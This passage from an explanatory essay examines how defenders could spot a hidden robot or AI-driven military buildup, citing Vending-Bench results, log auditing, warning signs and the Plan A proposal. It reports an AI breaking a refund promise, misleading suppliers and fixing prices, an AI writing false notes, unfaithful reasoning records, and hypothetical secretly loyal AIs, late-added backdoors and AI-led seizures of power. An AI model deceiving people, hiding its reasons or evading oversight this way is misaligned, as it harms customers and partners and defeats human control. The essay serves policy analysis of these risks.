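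Results from Andon Labs' simulations are easier to compare because every model faces the same task. In *Vending-Bench*, a model starts with $500, pays $2 a day in fees and must order, price and sell goods over a long period. *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year.

| Test | Starting money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop, early 2025 | about $1,000 | under $800 |
| Wall Street Journal's shop, late 2025 | – | more than $1,000 in debt |
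| Vending-Bench, best model, early 2025 | $500 | $2,218 on average |
| Vending-Bench, one human player | $500 | $844 |
| Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | $500 | about $8,000 on average |

Some runs by the best model in early 2025 failed in bizarre ways that its average result does not show. In one, the model mistakenly treated the business as closed and, when the daily fee kept leaving its account, tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. The much better result in 2026 was still far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

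How Opus 4.6 made its money is more relevant to a hidden buildup than how much it made. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund, then decided not to send it. It also misled suppliers to get lower prices and agreed on prices with competing AIs. Nobody had trained it to run a shop dishonestly. An AI in charge of a factory might similarly conceal things from suppliers and auditors just because that helped it meet its goal.

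Running a vending machine is much simpler than running a group of factories, which has thousands of suppliers, dangerous machinery, safety inspectors and investments that take years to pay off. These tests are also weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026, which are much more capable than the models that ran the shops. Current systems could probably make many of a factory group's routine decisions if people checked the results, but running one for years without such checks would be much harder. A buildup might not require an AI to run a firm unchecked. Human executives who approved nearly everything it suggested would give it the same control, and could also correct its mistakes.

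### Who can read the logs?

AI-run firms could in one way be much easier to investigate than human-run ones. An AI manager works through text and software, so a computer can record every instruction it receives, every message it sends and every payment it makes. Investigators of human companies have hardly ever had such a good record, because people settle things in person or on the phone, and later forget or lie about why. Andon Labs could go back through a failed run and find the step where it went wrong, such as a model assuming that goods had arrived before they had.

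Such a log is useful only to someone who can get it. If a factory rents its AI from a developer, both may have copies. If the factory runs the AI on its own computers, the only copy may be in the hands of the factory, which is the suspect. If the AI has a secret loyalty, the developer who could best supply the logs may also be the person the AI is loyal to.

The defender would also have far too much to read. Suppose a factory group uses 1,000 AI agents that each write a million words a day. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 120,000 words in an eight-hour day, so reading everything would take more than 8,000 people. About 83 people could read a random 1%. If the plan appeared in ten separate messages, that sample would have only about a 10% chance of including one of them. With 100 messages, the chance rises to 63%. The defender would therefore want an AI to do the reading, and would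 have to be confident that this AI had no hidden loyalty.

Engineers can make logs hard to rewrite. A common method gives each record r_t a short digital fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

h_t = H(h_{t−1}, r_t)

Here H is a function that turns any text into a fingerprint, and nobody can practically find a different text with the same fingerprint. Changing an old record changes every fingerprint after it. If an inspector receives the latest fingerprint every night, the inspector can tell if the company later alters last month's records.

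But this protects only what the AI wrote, which may have been false when it was written. At the end of March 2025, Claudius became confused about whether it was human and told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. Claudius probably wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but an exact copy of its notes would still have misled an investigator.

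Records of an AI's reasoning have the same weakness. In a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers put hints in test questions and measured how often a hint that a model used appeared in its written reasoning. It appeared about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek's R1. An inspector who read in an AI's records that a factory had ordered extra motors "to meet expected demand" therefore couldn't be sure that this was the reason.

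Records of actions are more useful than explanations, because a defender can cross-check them against the records of suppliers, banks and customers. A domestic government could require large AI-run factories to keep such records and file digital fingerprints of them with an outside body. It could then get a court order to see the full records if the figures didn't match. A foreign government would have no such power, and the host country might refuse to share the records for the same reasons it might turn away inspectors.

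## Signs that could still separate a threat from commercial growth

A foreign government that can't get an AI-run factory's logs has to look for signs of a buildup that are visible from outside. Anyone hiding a buildup can disguise their plants to show fewer of these signs, and a boom can make the signs more common at honest firms by giving those firms new reasons to behave unusually.

In the earlier case, 5 of 10,000 plants are threatening. If a sign appears at 80% of the threatening plants and 0.1% of the others, about 29% of the plants with the sign would be threatening. If a boom raised the rate among innocent plants to 1%, that share would fall to about 4%.

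### Explosives, propellants and warhead parts

Most weapons have to carry something that burns or explodes, which most factories don't need. The main exception is mines and quarries, which use blasting explosives in bulk and would use far more in Binder's fast-growing economy because of its demand for metal. But most blasting explosives are cheap mixtures based on ammonium nitrate, which work poorly in small warheads. Compact military explosives and fuses have fewer civilian buyers. Some civilian and military uses still overlap. Oil companies open up wells with shaped charges, the basic device in many anti-tank warheads, and some commercial space rockets burn solid propellant.

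A million drones carrying a kilogram of explosive each would need 1,000 tonnes of it. The builder could buy the explosives last, but would then have to wait for them. Even at ten times the American production rate of March 2026, making a million artillery shells would take almost three months. A state could instead stockpile explosives slowly and say it was refilling its army's reserves, but a robot company couldn't use that excuse.

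Explosives are a much better sign of a buildup by a small group or an AI system than of one by a state. Most governments already license explosives, so police could quickly question a maker of delivery robots that ordered detonators.

### Machines that nobody buys

Commercial firms lose money on machines that sit idle in a warehouse. Binder's $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, so leaving 100,000 of them unused for a year would waste about $26 billion of work. At first, a boom would make idle robots more suspicious, because honest owners would badly want to use them. Idle robots would become a weaker sign later, as robots became plentiful and their work became cheap.

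In China, the lack of an ordinary commercial buyer is already a weak sign of a threat. The Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap* describes how Beijing is using state-owned companies as anchor customers for humanoid robots, partly to create demand and collect data. Beijing wants the capacity to deploy tens of thousands of humanoids by the end of 2026. A Chinese robot without an ordinary commercial buyer may therefore be part of an announced industrial policy. Honest firms can also make too many robots. Tobin and Wu (2025) reported in *Beijing warns robot makers about moving too fast* that the machines couldn't yet do much.

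A patient builder could sell or lease its robots to real customers and keep a way to take control of them later, so it wouldn't need a stockpile.

### Odd locations and thick walls

Companies usually build factories near power, transport and customers, and they don't pay to protect them from air raids. A builder that expected a counterattack might scatter its plants or bury them, much as the superpowers put missiles in silos.

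Fortified, remote sites with their own power are a much weaker sign of a threat during an AI boom. AI companies already build gas plants beside data centres, and they have good reason to fear theft and sabotage. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes special regions of the United States for AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, and warns that the industry spends too little on defending itself against foreign states. If the government took that advice, honest AI companies would be expected to build fortified compounds with their own power stations. Automated factories could also move to remote places because they wouldn't need many workers nearby.

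Air defences around a robot factory in a peaceful country would be hard to explain commercially. But a builder planning a single surprise attack could do without protection, and robots working on customers' premises are already scattered across the country.

### Tests and exercises

Armies practise because untested plans go wrong. Robots can practise much less visibly, because a skill that works in one robot can be copied to the rest. If 300 robots complete a task without a failure, the builder can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and 300 robots would fit in a warehouse. But some faults appear only at full scale. A radio network that works for 300 robots might fail when a million start moving, so a careful builder would want at least one large exercise, which it could present as a flood-relief drill.

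Civilian robot training is growing too. According to the Wilson Center, Chinese provincial governments and state-owned companies have to set up real workplaces for robots and evaluate the robots' safety and reliability there. Beijing also holds a half marathon for humanoid robots. A defender who saw hundreds of machines crossing rough ground together could easily think of an innocent explanation. Training with live ammunition would be harder to explain, but better simulators will probably reduce the need for it.

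### Refusing inspectors

Honest owners also turn inspectors away to protect their secrets, and a boom gives them more designs worth protecting. The defender can learn more from a refusal by offering an inspection that an innocent owner could easily accept. For example, a neutral inspector might count the robots leaving a plant without entering the production hall. An owner who rejected that offer after giving customers and insurers a full tour would look suspicious.

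A clever builder would agree to the inspection and then delay it. In the first example of a defender racing a builder, the defender had six months to spare, and five one-month delays would use up most of that time.

### Control over machines already sold

A manufacturer that can send new software to its robots can, in principle, change what all of them do. Honest manufacturers need this ability to fix faults, so the defender can't treat it as a sign of a buildup. A secret channel that owners couldn't switch off would be a much better sign.

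Many robots already work in places where hidden control would be dangerous. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *The Robot Is Not the Problem* (2026) describes machines that crawl through American oil pipelines, patrol electricity substations, haul ore at mines and move containers at the largest ports. The risks it lists include surveillance backdoors, which are secret ways into a device.

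A boom would put robots in the hands of more independent owners and researchers, who might find a crude backdoor. But the builder could add the backdoor in a routine update the night before an attack. Experts who examined the robots a month earlier would have found nothing because the backdoor wasn't there yet. If the AI running the robots were secretly loyal to the builder, the builder might not need a backdoor.

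| Sign | Honest explanation | Easiest disguise | Effect of a boom | Value to the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives and warhead parts | Mining, oil wells, space launches | Get them last | Slightly weaker | High, if the attack needs them |
| Unsold or idle machines | Overproduction, state-ordered purchases | Lease them out and take control later | Stronger at first, then weaker | Moderate; low in China |
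| Remote or fortified sites | Cheap power, fear of theft or sabotage | Do without protection | Much weaker | Low |
| Tests and exercises | Ordinary robot training | Small trials and simulation | Weaker | Moderate for large exercises |
| Refusal of access | Trade secrets | Agree, then delay | Weaker | Low, unless the inspection protects secrets |
| Hidden command channel | Badly designed maintenance software | Add it in a late update | Crude ones easier to find, more updates to check | High if found in time |

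### Robots with no weapon parts

The hardest case for a defender is a large number of general-purpose robots under a single controller. Binder points out that a humanoid robot uses much the same kinds of parts as a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. A million such robots could stack shelves one day and occupy government buildings the next with no change to their hardware.

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could make such a force easy to direct. Luisa Rodriguez, who has interviewed the AI 2027 co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, says he pictures car factories switching to making robots while superintelligent AIs in a data centre control the robots' movements. Kokotajlo expects robot armies under superintelligent command to eventually hold the real hard power, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

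The defender would need to find out who could redirect the robots. Satellite photographs can't show that, and instruments may not either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which looked identical from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, because the two carried different warheads. AI has no comparable test that independent experts could check against an objective standard. Two identical robots could obey different people, and the only physical difference would be the data stored in their chips.

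### What a robot army would still need

A robot that can stack shelves would still need ammunition to fight an army, electricity every few hours and spare parts when it breaks. If thousands of robots gather in one place, artillery can destroy them. In Ukraine, most ground robots carry supplies, and people still operate and repair them. A state that sent robots across a defended border would therefore probably need munitions, transport and protected bases, which the defender could look for.

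This reply is much less reassuring if the robots are already inside the country. Machines that work at ports, mines and substations are part of the supply system, so they could cut off fuel or electricity without first moving an army's worth of supplies. They might also take weapons from an armoury instead of making their own. A small group or an AI system is more likely than a state planning an invasion to attack this way.

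How long a robot force could hold out would depend on how much it still needed people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra argues that AI able to sustain and expand itself without humans is nearly imminent, while Timothy Lee thinks it may never arrive. If Lee is right, human workers could eventually stop the force by refusing to maintain it. But a coup could succeed long before the robots wore out, and its leaders could then force or pay people to repair them.

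### Plan A

If commercial and threatening robots look the same, governments could try to create a difference between them. One of the most detailed proposals is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* describes a future in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

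Most of Plan A is about computing. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that both countries could audit. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by a contributor to the scenario, gives the team's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The team thinks a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

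Plan A also covers robots and industry, because uneven growth could restart the arms race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's in ten years. The participating countries would therefore confine AI-assisted industry to special economic zones they all monitor. According to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, they would also limit the growth of robot and computing production to fourfold a year. The United States could have at most 80 million robots in 2032, and each robot permit would cost around $200,000.

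Allowing large robot factories only in approved zones would help a defender, because inspectors could treat any large factory outside them as a violation without having to guess its purpose. But they would still have to judge the factories inside the zones, and in the AI 2027 scenario the dangerous buildup took place in officially approved zones.

The cap would also allow a very large robot force. If the American cap grew fourfold a year, doubling every six months, it would reach 320 million in 2033, nearly one robot for every American. Governments are expected to miss 1.5% of chips. If they missed the same share of 80 million robots, they would overlook 1.2 million, close to the number of Americans on active military duty.

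The permit price would also give ordinary companies a strong incentive to run robots without permits, because a $200,000 permit would cost more than six times as much as Binder's $30,000 robot. A secret builder could hide among these companies, since inspectors would find many illegal robots whose owners only wanted to save money.

Buyers of robots would pay for the cap directly. If the US government auctioned 80 million permits at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, about half of today's annual US output, though the economy in the scenario would be much larger by then. If it gave the permits away, the companies that received them would gain that value instead. Everyone else would lose out through slower growth, although the economy 80,000 Hours describes would still roughly double every year.

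The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. China would lose much of its lead if each country's cap depended on its population, while the United States would object to caps based on existing robot numbers. The countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving the cap out of the main deal and adding it a year or two later. That seems sensible while robots are scarce, but a two-year delay could be risky in a fast boom. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* is otherwise enthusiastic about the scenario but says a more detailed explanation of its robotics forecasts would have been welcome.

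*Plan A* puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5–20%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects objections from people who think neither government would agree, or who fear that controls on computing would lead to authoritarian rule. Mowshowitz accepts that the restrictions have real drawbacks but doesn't think they amount to authoritarianism. Whether they do would depend partly on what inspectors could do with the information they collected.

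### Separating civilian machines by design

Governments could require civilian products to be less useful for a buildup. The closest existing proposal concerns home computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that nobody could secretly gather 5–10% of the world's computers today. But if production grew tenfold, the same number of machines would be only 0.5–1% of the total, and someone might collect them without causing alarm. Plan A suggests that if production looked likely to reach about twice today's level, governments might introduce tradable permits, redesign consumer chips so they can't train AI, or both.

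A similar rule for robots could let companies sell weak or slow models freely but require permits for stronger ones. The limit would have to be in the motors or gearboxes, since an owner could quickly remove a software limit. Such a limit would make robots less useful to honest buyers, because a robot too weak to carry a heavy weapon would also be too weak to lift a hospital patient.

Separating military from civilian factories would raise costs, mainly for the armed forces. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) argues that high-volume commercial markets increasingly drive military performance. The United States makes only hundreds or thousands of each type of missile a year, and some cost millions of dollars each. An army that couldn't use commercial factories would lose the savings from mass production. China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to integrate the two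 sectors, so neither country seems likely to separate its factories unless the other does too.

### Registers of robots and their parts

A register could list each large robot's serial number, owner and usual location, much as governments register cars. It would make diversion harder if inspectors could compare it with sales and with the robots they found in use. It would always contain some errors, because owners scrap or move robots without reporting it. If 1% of the entries for 80 million robots were wrong, inspectors would have 800,000 errors to sort through.

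It would be easier to start by counting parts because fewer companies make them. According to Six Degrees of Robotics' *China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy*, 35–45% of China's high-value robot components come from Japan. MERICS's *Embodied AI* reports that China's humanoid industry depends on Nvidia's chips and software. These suppliers' records could therefore provide a count that Chinese robot makers didn't control. Precision reducers would be especially useful to count because they are scarce. Denain and Rivière calculate that today's supply would be enough for only about 750,000 four-legged robots a year.

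This opportunity may not last, because China is trying to make more of these parts itself. In December 2025, its industry ministry set up a standards committee for humanoids, which could set common rules for identifying robots. Manufacturers would pay to mark and report their products, and owners would give up some privacy, since even the registered location of a home robot could be sensitive.

### Limits on remote command

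Governments could also limit how quickly anyone can change a robot fleet's behaviour. If a new update could reach at most 1% of the fleet each day, redirecting a million robots would take 100 days, and the defender might notice the change in the first 10,000 on day one.

But urgent repairs would be just as slow. If hackers found a fault in the software, robots would get the fix after about 50 days on average. An outside body could approve faster updates in an emergency, though an attacker might then try to deceive or capture that body. Owners would bear most of the risk from slow repairs, and manufacturers would pay for testing and approval.

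Inspectors would have to check that the limit worked. *AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes *verification zones*, the parts of a system that AI must not control, such as those that govern the use of force. Inspectors would examine only the software for those zones, so the rest of the system would stay private. The method would suit an armed drone with a separate weapon-release mechanism. It would work less well for a humanoid robot that uses the same arms to lift boxes and to hit people, but inspectors could still examine the part that accepts updates.

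Some governments may prefer to ban a rival's robots. The Roko's Basilisk newsletter *Borrowed Time For Robots* compares America's robot ban to its ban on Chinese cars. Such a ban could reduce the risk from foreign manufacturers, but not from a domestic company or its AI. Buyers would face higher prices and have less choice.

Kill switches have a similar weakness. The reviewer of Plan A mentions provisions to bomb robots or make them self-destruct if the deal collapses, but doubts that these provisions are reliable. A self-destruct system is also a form of remote command, so anyone who took it over could disable the robots running a country's ports and power stations.

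### Managed inspection

*Managed inspection* follows the same principle as Daley's filterability. Inspectors get enough access to answer one narrow question and see little else. The neutron measurements on Soviet missiles did this well. For robots, the question might be how many left a factory, or which computers could send them commands.

Checking individual robots would be difficult. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that detailed regulation of mobile AI-enabled devices such as weapons faces severe political challenges. It also argues that research and policy changes now could reduce the cost and security risks of later agreements.

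If a data centre directed the robots, inspectors might learn more there than by visiting factories. 80,000 Hours estimates that the hardware for verifying Plan A's data centres would cost a few billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Those estimates don't cover robots. A $100 monitoring device in each of 80 million robots would cost $8 billion, not including the cost of inspectors to examine the results. Governments could charge manufacturers for the equipment, but would probably have to pay the inspectors themselves.

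### Watching conversion time instead of intent

A defender could ask how quickly the existing machines could become a threat instead of guessing at intentions. This would cover a government that hadn't yet decided to attack, and an AI whose human owners were completely honest.

Suppose a robot fleet needs one day for new software, 30 days to fit weapons and 90 days to make ammunition. If its controller can do all three at once, conversion takes 90 days. A defender that needs 20 days to notice and 60 to respond has 10 days to spare. If the controller already has the ammunition, conversion takes only 30 days and the defender is too late. The defender should therefore watch ammunition most closely. It could check its estimates by giving engineers an ordinary commercial robot and timing how long they take to turn it into a weapon.

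Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, uses the same reasoning to criticize Plan A, which it compares to halting a fire outside a city and then building huge structures out of flammable material. *Additional research for Plan A* explains that if the agreement collapsed, countries could quickly redirect the extra computing power they had built under it. A large stock of robots could pose a similar problem, even if every country had obeyed the rules until the collapse.

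Plan A proposes to reduce the danger by making much of the new computing power easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country's rival could more easily seize them. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz can't imagine Canadian voters accepting this. Keeping a country's robots abroad would be even harder, because they have to be where the work is.

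Rules based on conversion time would restrict companies that had done nothing wrong. A robot maker might have to keep its factories away from munitions plants or accept slower software updates because of what someone else could do with its products. The defender could also shorten its own response time, for example by keeping inspectors ready and stockpiling weapons. It wouldn't need a rival's permission for that, but its taxpayers would pay even if no attack came.
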